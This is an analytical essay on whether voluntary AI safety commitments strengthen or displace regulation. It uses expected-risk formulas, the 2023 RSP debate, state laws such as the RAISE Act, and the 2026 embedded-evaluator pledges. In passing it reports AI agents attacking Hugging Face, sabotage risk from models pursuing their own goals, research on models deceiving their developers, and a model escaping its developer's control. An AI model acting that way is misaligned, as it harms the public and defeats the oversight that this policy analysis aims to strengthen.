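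Someone who rejects a voluntary safety framework because an expert, impartial regulator would do better may be making the mistake Demsetz described. The regulator that a legislature would actually create might be understaffed and dependent on the companies for its test results. It could still be better than the voluntary framework, but the case for it has to account for those flaws. A developer makes the same mistake if it rejects regulation as clumsy by comparing it with a company that always keeps its promises.

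People who don't want to pay for a safeguard have a reason to call it unattainable. Demsetz's warning doesn't excuse a company for withholding a promise it could easily make, such as a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference.

The claim that a developer can't protect its weights from states holds only if the developer has already decided to keep going at something like its current speed. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic might be able to protect its weights by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting its models to very limited settings. He thought this would be a bad idea for a company whose competitors carried on.

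Critics of the second-best theorem have made a similar complaint, asking why policymakers should treat a distortion as fixed when they could remove it. Lipsey answers that governments didn't create many of the distortions in an economy and couldn't remove them all at once. One developer can say much the same about its competitors. A government that could make them all slow down would find that answer harder to give, and the best use of nine security teams is a poor guide to what that government should require.

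### How much of an ideal a path needs

The objections from Gaus and from Lipsey and Lancaster are strongest against detailed blueprints. A blueprint for AI safety would specify the regulator, the audits and the security measures, and people would have to guess how these would work together. Setting a risk limit requires much less guesswork, because a legislature can decide that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is the most it will accept without knowing which institutions could achieve that.

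But a developer can't choose its next step from a limit alone. The developer with nine teams could know that its 5.3% is 53 times the limit and still not know what to do next year. It also needs at least a rough account of which safeguards could bring the risk down to 0.1%, how long each would take to build, and which would be useless until the others were in place. It will have to revise that account as it learns more. A simple comparison is enough for it to put ordinary security first in this year's budget, but it can't decide whether to start on the hardware without some idea of which safeguards it eventually wants in place.

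## Whether partial commitments lead to stronger rules or replace them

Christiano, Karnofsky and their critics all think that voluntary commitments can't contain the risks from AI without a law. If they are right, the most important effect of a commitment may be to raise or lower the chance of such a law.

A commitment can make a law more likely. When a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and protects its weights, legislators can see that this is possible and roughly what it costs. They can copy the company's wording, and the company has a reason to want its competitors to bear the same costs. But a commitment can also take the place of a law. Voters who hear that companies have safety policies may worry less, campaigners may turn to other problems, and companies can tell legislators that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

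### How much displacement a commitment can afford

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with neither a commitment nor a law, and 9% with the commitment alone. A law would cut it to 4%, with or without the commitment. If the company makes no commitment, the law has a 40% chance of passing, so the expected risk is:

0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 10% = 7.6%

If the company makes the commitment and the law's chance becomes q, the expected risk is:

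q × 4% + (1 − q) × 9% = 9% − (q × 5%)

That is below 7.6% only if q is above 28%. The commitment still helps if it lowers the law's chance of passing by less than 12 percentage points, but a larger drop makes it harmful.

| Chance of a law with the commitment | Expected risk | Change from 7.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0% | 1.6 points lower |
| 40% | 7.0% | 0.6 points lower |
| 28% | 7.6% | None |
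| 20% | 8.0% | 0.4 points higher |
| 0% | 9.0% | 1.4 points higher |

Someone who looked only at the company's own conduct would credit the commitment with a one-point improvement in every row.

For the general case, let p be the law's chance without the commitment and RL the risk with a law. R0 is again the risk at the baseline, here with neither a commitment nor a law, and R1 is the risk with the commitment alone. As long as a law would reduce risk further than the commitment does, the commitment lowers expected risk if:

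q > [p(R0 − RL) − (R0 − R1)] / (R1 − RL)

The same condition, written as the largest fall in the law's chance that the commitment can cause without doing harm, is:

p − q < (1 − p)(R0 − R1) / (R1 − RL)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 1/5, or 12 percentage points. The commitment's own improvement, R0 − R1, counts only if no law would have passed without the commitment, so the formula multiplies it by 1 − p. It then divides by R1 − RL, which is what the public loses each time the commitment prevents a law.

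A commitment that cut the risk to 7% would help even if it left the law no chance of passing, because 7% is below 7.6%. One that cut the risk only to 9.8% would do harm if it lowered the law's chance by much more than two percentage points. A developer making a weak commitment therefore has to claim little for it, because reassuring many people could lower the law's chance enough to outweigh the benefit.

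The law's chances matter as much as the commitment's quality. If the law initially had only a 10% chance, the expected risk without the commitment would be 9.4%, and the commitment would be worth making even if it ruled out the law. In this example, the same is true whenever the law's initial chance is below about 17%. Two people can therefore agree on everything a commitment does and still disagree about whether to welcome it, because only one of them thinks a strong law is achievable.

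A commitment can also change what the law contains. Suppose it raises the chance of a law from 40% to 70%, but legislators copy the companies' policies and the resulting law cuts the risk only to 7%. The expected risk is then 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 9% = 7.6%, the same as without the commitment, even though a law is much more likely.

### The dispute of October 2023

In October 2023 the British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety and had asked seven companies to set out their safety policies. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was a month old, and people worried about AI were arguing over whether to support such policies or campaign for a pause.

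Christiano thought Anthropic's policy was a real step forward but far from ideal, and he expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely. He thought regulators would learn what companies already did, everyone would gain experience with the procedures, and the idea that AI might need serious precautions would become respectable. He wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. In the formula's terms, he believed q was higher than p. He also seems to have thought p was low, because where he had seen people discuss RSPs, the likely alternative was less action.

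Karnofsky agreed. In *We're not ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have paused AI development under global regulation. He doubted that a coalition for this existed, and feared that campaigning for it might produce a leaky or short-lived pause instead. People who thought the dangers were remote could still accept an RSP, because they had only to agree that certain conditions would justify stopping. He also thought good regulation would be very hard to design, so somebody should make a first attempt and learn from its faults.

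Karnofsky admitted that governments might respond to RSPs by not regulating, or by writing the companies' policies into law and going no further. He thought the risk was low. If the public strongly supported regulation, legislators would treat the companies' own standards as a minimum. If it didn't, industry standards that included conditional pauses would be a major gain. A law is likely in the first case and unlikely in the second, whatever companies do. He didn't discuss the case in which company policies are most likely to displace regulation, where legislators are undecided and a reassuring policy might tip them against acting.

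Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued to the campaigners that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into RSPs. He expected companies to accept limits on future models more readily than limits that would immediately cost them money. He added that governments know how to respond when most of an industry has adopted a standard and a few reckless firms hold out. He also thought early successes would give safety advocates more influence, citing research that American presidents tend to gain influence when Congress passes their bills.

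Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, expected RSPs to be harmful by default. He had spent months studying how other industries, especially nuclear power, manage risk, and he objected that RSPs set no limits in terms of probability. Anthropic, for example, described one danger as "unlikely" in its policy without indicating whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He also thought the name was misleading, because "responsible scaling" implies, before any tests have been run, that a company will keep scaling. He suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

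Campos was most concerned that supporters could answer criticism of a weak policy by pointing to the strong policies that RSPs might become. He asked for an example of any industry whose standards had gone from weak to strong within five years. Aviation standards had improved, but over decades and after many crashes. He also doubted that policymakers could tell an ambitious RSP from a weak one, because the difference lay in details that nobody had quantified. He thought companies could therefore easily persuade them to accept a weak one.

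Hubinger replied that nearly all of Campos's post was about whether existing RSPs were sufficient, and agreed that they weren't. The two disagreed about whether adopting RSPs as policy now would make better laws easier or harder to pass later. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give legislators many more chances to act. Campos thought dangerous models might arrive before anyone could revise a weak law.

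In the earlier example, a 70% chance of a law that leaves 7% risk was no better than having no commitment. If the legislature then had a 50% chance of strengthening that law in time to cut the risk to 4%, the law would leave an average risk of 5.5%, and the overall expected risk would fall from 7.6% to about 6.6%. Hubinger's case depends on that chance to strengthen the law, which Campos thinks would come too late.

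### An F and 82% for the same policy

In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares reviewed six policies that companies had sent the British government. He judged that none came close to adequate, but that some were "importantly better than others". He ranked Anthropic's first, OpenAI's close behind and Meta's last. He would have given every company an F, though some would have scored much higher within that grade.

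Academic reviewers gave the same documents much higher marks. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic scored 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. These reviewers assessed whether each company had met the government's requests, while Soares asked whether the policies would prevent a catastrophe. A minister who read only the reviewers' scores could easily have concluded that the leading companies had done nearly enough to prevent one, which the scores did not measure.

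Soares called it a good first step for companies to name conditions under which they would pause, though he wanted the default reversed, so that a company would pause unless it could show a real need to continue. But he thought governments had more important things to do, such as limiting the computing power used for training, monitoring chips, and planning for the day when companies report that they can't proceed safely. He also proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company creates, so that nobody would have to rely on the company's word. A government that devotes its limited attention to collecting safety policies may postpone all of these measures without deciding against them.

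Some campaigners said partial commitments were already displacing stronger rules. Leahy and Gabe (Connor Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture) wrote in 2023 that when they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they often heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, because so many of its members had endorsed RSPs. They also complained that Anthropic's chief executive had used the company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC Evals had called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground", which also placed a moratorium at one end of the range. Leahy and Gabe's account is good first-hand evidence of what people told them, but it does little to show how those people would have acted without RSPs.

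Karnofsky wrote that it felt wrong to oppose an improvement on the grounds that people might mistake it for enough. One reader answered that an RSP isn't an improvement if people do mistake it for enough. Karnofsky was comparing R1 with R0, and the reader was comparing the two expected risks, with q included.

### From company policies to law

Governments have since taken up the companies' idea several times. The companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they couldn't keep below them. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* describes this as basically a promise to write RSPs. Some companies later broke that promise, but eight months after Anthropic published its policy, such documents had become an international expectation. The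 post welcomes the commitments but notes that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them, and mainly noticed which companies had one. If that is how the public judges companies, a weak policy can reassure people as well as a strong one.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act makes compulsory. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to write a framework with tiers of risk, plan safeguards for each tier and protect their model weights. Companies had already done all of this in their own policies. The chapter also asks for reports to a regulator and, in most cases, evaluation by outsiders. By December 2025, METR was citing the code and California's SB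 53 in its comparison of companies' policies.

In the United States, the states acted first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is typical. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks, which they must review every year, must cover how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, decide on deployment, use outside evaluators and secure model weights. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a new state-backed research centre will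 help officials review the frameworks.

| Measure | Taken from company frameworks | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Thresholds with safeguards attached | A deadline for publishing |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Risk tiers, safeguards, security of model weights | Reports to a regulator, outside evaluation |
| California's SB 53 (in force from 2026) | A published framework | Incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers, fines |
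| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | A published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, registration, regular reports on risks from models used inside the company |
| Illinois's SB 315 (in force from 2027) | A published framework | Independent audits |

This record is evidence against the fear that company policies would stop governments from legislating at all. It doesn't show that the policies caused the laws. ChatGPT's success and warnings from well-known scientists had put AI on legislators' agendas before Anthropic published a policy, so legislators might have passed laws anyway. But the policies clearly shaped the laws' contents. The three state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, and largely let the developer decide which abilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough.

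In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that RSPs would serve as a testing ground for regulation. In February 2026, he wrote that a requirement to have something like an RSP made up much of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. But he thought no law had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. He believed this was because policymakers cared enormously about not slowing the industry, and so found it much easier to require what developers already did. If he is right, companies can strengthen future laws by adopting safeguards that barely slow them down. They can't make a compulsory pause easier to pass in the same way, because a pause is meant to slow them down.

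His observation needs some qualification. The EU code asks companies to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, which is a kind of conditional pause, although each company writes its own test. Two American legislatures have also passed bills stricter than the laws now in force. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the New York legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban, and the governor then negotiated a final version modelled largely on SB 53.

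In both states, governors who didn't want to sign a ban could instead sign a law based on company frameworks. It looks as if partial commitments replaced stronger rules here, but the governors were also under heavy pressure from the industry and might have signed nothing without the milder option. SB 1047 is evidence that partial commitments can also lead to stronger rules, since it would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols much like those some already had.

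There are signs of the later strengthening that Hubinger expected. Illinois took California's approach and added annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026). On 18 November, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California had recommended legislation with safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. These are still recommendations, but they came less than a year after SB 53 took effect.

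A weak law can also displace a stronger one, and this question has come up in Congress. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill circulated by Anthropic that would go beyond California's law by requiring regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, but would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

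Anthropic's bill would also allow the government to halt a model, but only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This power is closer to a compulsory pause than anything in the state laws. Whether the bill would justify losing the state laws it replaced depends on what the states would otherwise have passed, which, like p, has to be guessed.

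### Evidence from chemicals, voluntary pledges and carbon taxes

We can't observe what would have happened since 2023 without RSPs, but researchers have studied voluntary measures in other fields by comparing companies that joined them with companies that didn't, or by showing a voluntary measure to some people and not to others.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known case. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded a few years later with codes of good practice that all its members had to adopt, but it set no explicit penalties for members that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions each facility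 had to report to the government with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than firms outside it.

King and Lenox measured the direct effect of a commitment, which is R0 − R1 in the break-even model, and found none. The model implies that when R1 equals R0, a commitment does net harm if it lowers the chance of a law by even one percentage point.

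Like Responsible Care, early safety frameworks carried no penalties. State laws have since begun to fine companies that don't follow their published frameworks, so companies covered by those laws are no longer in the same position as the chemical firms. The comparison is also weaker because hundreds of chemical firms could hide behind a shared reputation, while journalists and rivals closely watch each of the few leading AI developers. The risk of an AI catastrophe is also far harder to measure than chemical emissions, which makes it harder to catch an AI company that has improved only its documents.

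Self-regulation can be stricter than the chemical firms' scheme. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power companies set up and paid for an institute that inspects their plants intensively and works closely with the government's regulator. The chemical firms' experience is therefore a warning about commitments without enforcement, not about every voluntary scheme.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested directly whether voluntary action by companies displaces government regulation. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules. They varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much participants wanted the government to step in. Fairly modest programmes reduced support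 for stricter regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Activists and officials know more than most voters, but the evidence doesn't show that they were harder to reassure. The result about full participation is awkward for supporters of RSPs, who have worked to get every leading developer to adopt one. Universal adoption should lower risk more than partial adoption, but this evidence suggests it would also weaken demand for a law more.

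But the experiments measured attitudes, and q is the chance that a law passes. A 12-point drop in support could defeat a bill with a narrow majority but make no difference to one that was already certain to pass or fail. Participants also judged the programmes at a single moment, so the experiments can't capture how voluntary programmes can, over several years, produce the tested practices and draft wording that make a law easier to write. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that reassurance occurs, but little evidence on whether preparation outweighs it.

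David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect with two government policies in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). A *nudge* changes people's behaviour without forbidding anything or charging them for it. The nudge in this study enrols households in a green energy plan unless they opt out. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, participants who learned of the nudge were less supportive of a carbon tax, which would cut emissions far more. The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

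A carbon tax raises prices for the people who answered the questions, so they had a personal motive to prefer the painless option. An AI safety law would burden most voters less directly, so they might be less eager for an excuse to avoid one. AI companies and legislators who fear losing an important industry do have a motive to look for such an excuse, and they have more influence over whether a law passes.

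Hagmann and his colleagues also found a remedy. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and participants liked the nudge as much as before. In 2023, Campos had proposed something similar for RSPs. He wanted each one to begin by stating that the company couldn't show it was sufficient, and to point to a second document describing the regulation that would be. Anthropic's policy has done part of this since February 2026 by setting out recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own plans. The experiments suggest that a company should also state how small its contribution is, which in the break-even example would mean saying that its commitment leaves nine tenths of the risk in place.

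## Conditional, postponed and temporary commitments

Developers often publish unfinished commitments. They may promise to define a safeguard later, to take on a duty only when their models become far more dangerous, or to stop if their competitors stop. Such a promise changes little at first, and its effect on risk depends on what the developer does when the time comes to keep it.

### Safeguards to be defined later

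Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, defined two of its AI Safety Levels in detail, ASL-2 for its current models and ASL-3 for the next level of danger. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later because it thought rules for systems that nobody had built would soon be out of date, but it promised to define the ASL-4 tests "before we first train ASL-3 models". Christiano praised this commitment, among other features of the policy.

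Anthropic withdrew the promise in March 2025 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected that a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards, and left their content to "a future update". It promised to describe them before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold.

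Eight days after that version took effect, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the missing definition the same day. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later pointed out that the policy then in force contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is nearing a threshold. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against the higher thresholds and concluded that it did not reach them. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped listing controls for future levels because it found such lists "overly rigid", and it now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

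By the direction standard, the 2023 promise improved on a policy that ignored ASL-4, and the March 2025 change was a step back from that promise. How large a step depends on the deadline. Anthropic had promised to finish the ASL-4 tests one level before they were needed, but after the change it only had to describe the safeguards before a model needed them. It gave up time it could have used to find out that a safeguard was harder to build than it had thought.

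Under the distance standard, an undefined safeguard earns no credit, however sincere the promise to define it. A developer that cannot yet specify its safeguards can still earn credit by stating the result it wants, such as keeping a well-funded state from stealing the model. This makes the standard less harsh than it seems for 2023, when nobody could have written a good list of ASL-4 controls.

### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

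Opus 4 is also the best example of safeguards introduced early. Anthropic said launching it under ASL-3 let the company test and refine the protections before they became necessary. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model weights. It also installed classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous answers about weapons. It reserved the right to remove or adjust these protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

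The step was less voluntary than the word "precaution" suggests, because the company's policy required the safeguard even if there was only doubt about whether a threshold had been reached.

This was a clear gain over ASL-2 by the direction standard, even if Opus 4 was never dangerous enough to need the protections. The measures were still narrow by the distance standard, because the company designed them to stop people from getting extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and didn't try to block every trick that might extract a single fact.

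The temporary measure has lasted. Anthropic never established that the risk was high, but it promises in its July 2026 policy to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic scientific training make such chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who dismissed the measure in May 2025 because the company could reverse it would have underestimated it.

In February 2026, Anthropic took the further precaution of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model. Its policy at the time required a written case about the dangers of models pursuing their own goals only once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

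### A requirement narrowed just before it applied

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to the threats ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

The company argued that the weapons threat it worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft. It believed employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For models that automate research, it feared sabotage by the model itself, which also doesn't require theft. Critics answered that the excluded group seemed to include any employee with access to systems that process the weights,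 and that outsiders didn't know how many that was.

Suppose that theft carried 5 units of risk under ASL-2, that ASL-3 as written in March would have left 2, and that the May version left 2.5. The May version then removed 2.5 units compared with the ASL-2 safeguards in force, but left 0.5 more than the March text would have. By the distance standard, the shortfall grew by that 0.5, whatever the reason for the change.

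Anthropic's argument about weapons may be right, but the timing is still a problem, because a company that had learned something about the threat would make the same edit in the same week as one that couldn't meet its own requirement. Anthropic said at the launch that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but it no longer made the launch depend on that work.

### A duty that starts only at a very high capability

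Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and says it is working toward regular outside review of these reports. But it must commission a full review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions.

One way to cross the "highly capable" threshold is for AI progress to double in speed. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a baseline year, so doubling the speed would multiply it by about 81 in a year. The company revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

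Outside review of Anthropic's reports might come too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report before it goes to the board. Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

Anthropic has done more than it is required to. METR reviewed several of its risk reports in the year before October 2026, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any capability level. Anthropic deserves credit for those reviews by the direction standard, but the requirement itself has added little so far.

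By the distance standard, the arrangement is circular. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has become "highly capable", and an outside check becomes compulsory only if the answer is yes, yet that decision is exactly the sort an outsider should check. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. The assessment shows that outsiders can check this question well before the duty requires it.

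### Promises to pause if others do

Some pledges depend on what competitors do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. The following month, Anthropic promised to delay development in certain circumstances involving competitors, and it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in others.

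Suppose three developers each promise to pause if the other two do. All three can keep their word forever without anyone pausing, because each is waiting for the others. The promises start to matter when somebody proposes a date and a way to check that everyone has stopped. By the direction standard, a promise is worth as much as it raises the chance of such an agreement. That could be a lot if officials had assumed the companies would refuse, and almost nothing if no one is trying to negotiate. By the distance standard, the shortfall stays the same until the pause begins.

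A pledge's value also depends on the evidence it requires. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead requires clear evidence of its lead, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether it has one. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because of uncertainty, but under this promise uncertainty leaves it free to proceed.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should also be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

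Later that month both companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a voluntary document in which the companies pledged to monitor their systems and have an independent outsider assess their safety practices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the accord left open how to conduct these reviews.

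Anthropic moved first with *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, which named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as a partner. Each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

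The terms of publication took longer to settle. On 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, despite what they had promised three weeks earlier. Anthropic said this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

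A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

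OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four organisations a particular topic. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce is spending six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

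| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate agreed topic for each |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff |
| Publication | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Terms differ; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read Slack, where employees talk to one another, and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee the company hasn't approved. It can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI answered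 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The limits matter because outsiders often don't know what to ask for. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they needed six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps.

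The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the programme by both standards. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but insisted that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company was retreating from the pledge.

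Altman set the ideal himself, so OpenAI's distance from it is unusually easy to measure. OpenAI can't dismiss employee-like access as a critic's unrealistic demand, because a competitor gave METR something close to it within five weeks. But OpenAI presented the programme as support for its much vaguer commitments under the accord, which it probably does meet. A company that makes a demanding promise and then signs a weaker one can report success by measuring itself against the second.

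### How often companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A company may have scored zero because it kept its security measures private, possibly for good reasons, so the scores show how little outsiders could confirm rather than the share of promises broken.

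The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because a company either published a framework or didn't. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, but ten months later only 60% of the signatories had a framework, by METR's count. Companies could also change what they had published. xAI, for example, promised outside testing in its draft framework and dropped the promise in the final version.

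Anthropic reviewed its own record in October 2024, after a year under its first policy, and listed four shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. One round of tests was three days late, for example, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In three of the four cases, the company responded partly by changing the rule or its wording. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. Few companies publish such a list, and Anthropic deserves credit for it. But a later reader who compares its conduct only with the current policy will find fewer breaches than there were.

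### Discounting a promise

A promise is worth less than the safeguard it describes, because the developer may not keep it. If k is the chance that it does, then:

expected improvement = k × (R0 − R1)

with R0 and R1 as before. Suppose a developer with a 10% risk of catastrophe promises a safeguard that would cut the risk to 4%. The promise is worth 6 percentage points if the developer is certain to keep it, and 2 points if the chance is one in three. A modest safeguard that already works and cuts the risk to 8% is worth just as much.

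A broken promise can also leave people worse off than no promise if regulators or customers relied on it. Suppose the risk is 10% with no promise, 4% if the promise is kept and 11% if it is broken. If k is the probability that the developer keeps the promise, the expected risk is 4% × k + 11% × (1 − k), which is below 10% only if k is more than one in seven.

A promise must be much more reliable to meet the distance standard than to meet the direction standard. Suppose the acceptable risk is 0.1% and the promised safeguard would cut the risk from 10% to 0.05%. If the developer has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the expected risk is about 1%, ten times the acceptable level. The chance would have to be about 99.5% to make the expected risk acceptable. Someone using the direction standard could reasonably be delighted with the promise at 90%, because it lowers the expected risk from 10% to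 about 1%.

Conditional pledges need a further discount for the chance that their conditions are never met. If the condition for a promised pause has a 5% chance of being met, and the developer would then keep its word 60% of the time, the pledge has a 3% chance of leading to a pause. This discount shouldn't apply to safeguards tied to a dangerous capability threshold, because if no model reaches the threshold, there is no danger to prevent. The discount for those pledges should instead cover the chance that the developer fails to notice that a model has crossed the threshold, or changes the threshold first.

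No record provides a value for k that can be used directly. The 60% from Seoul concerns publishing a document, which is easy compared with delaying a model. Promises also tend to be harder to keep when they matter most. For example, suppose a developer has to honour a safeguard on ten occasions. On eight of them, doing so is easy and prevents 1 unit of risk each time. On the other two, it means a costly delay and prevents 10 units each time. If the developer honours the safeguard only on the eight easy occasions, it keeps its promise 80% of the time but prevents only 8 of the 28 units, or 29%.

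### Telling a transitional measure from a permanent exemption

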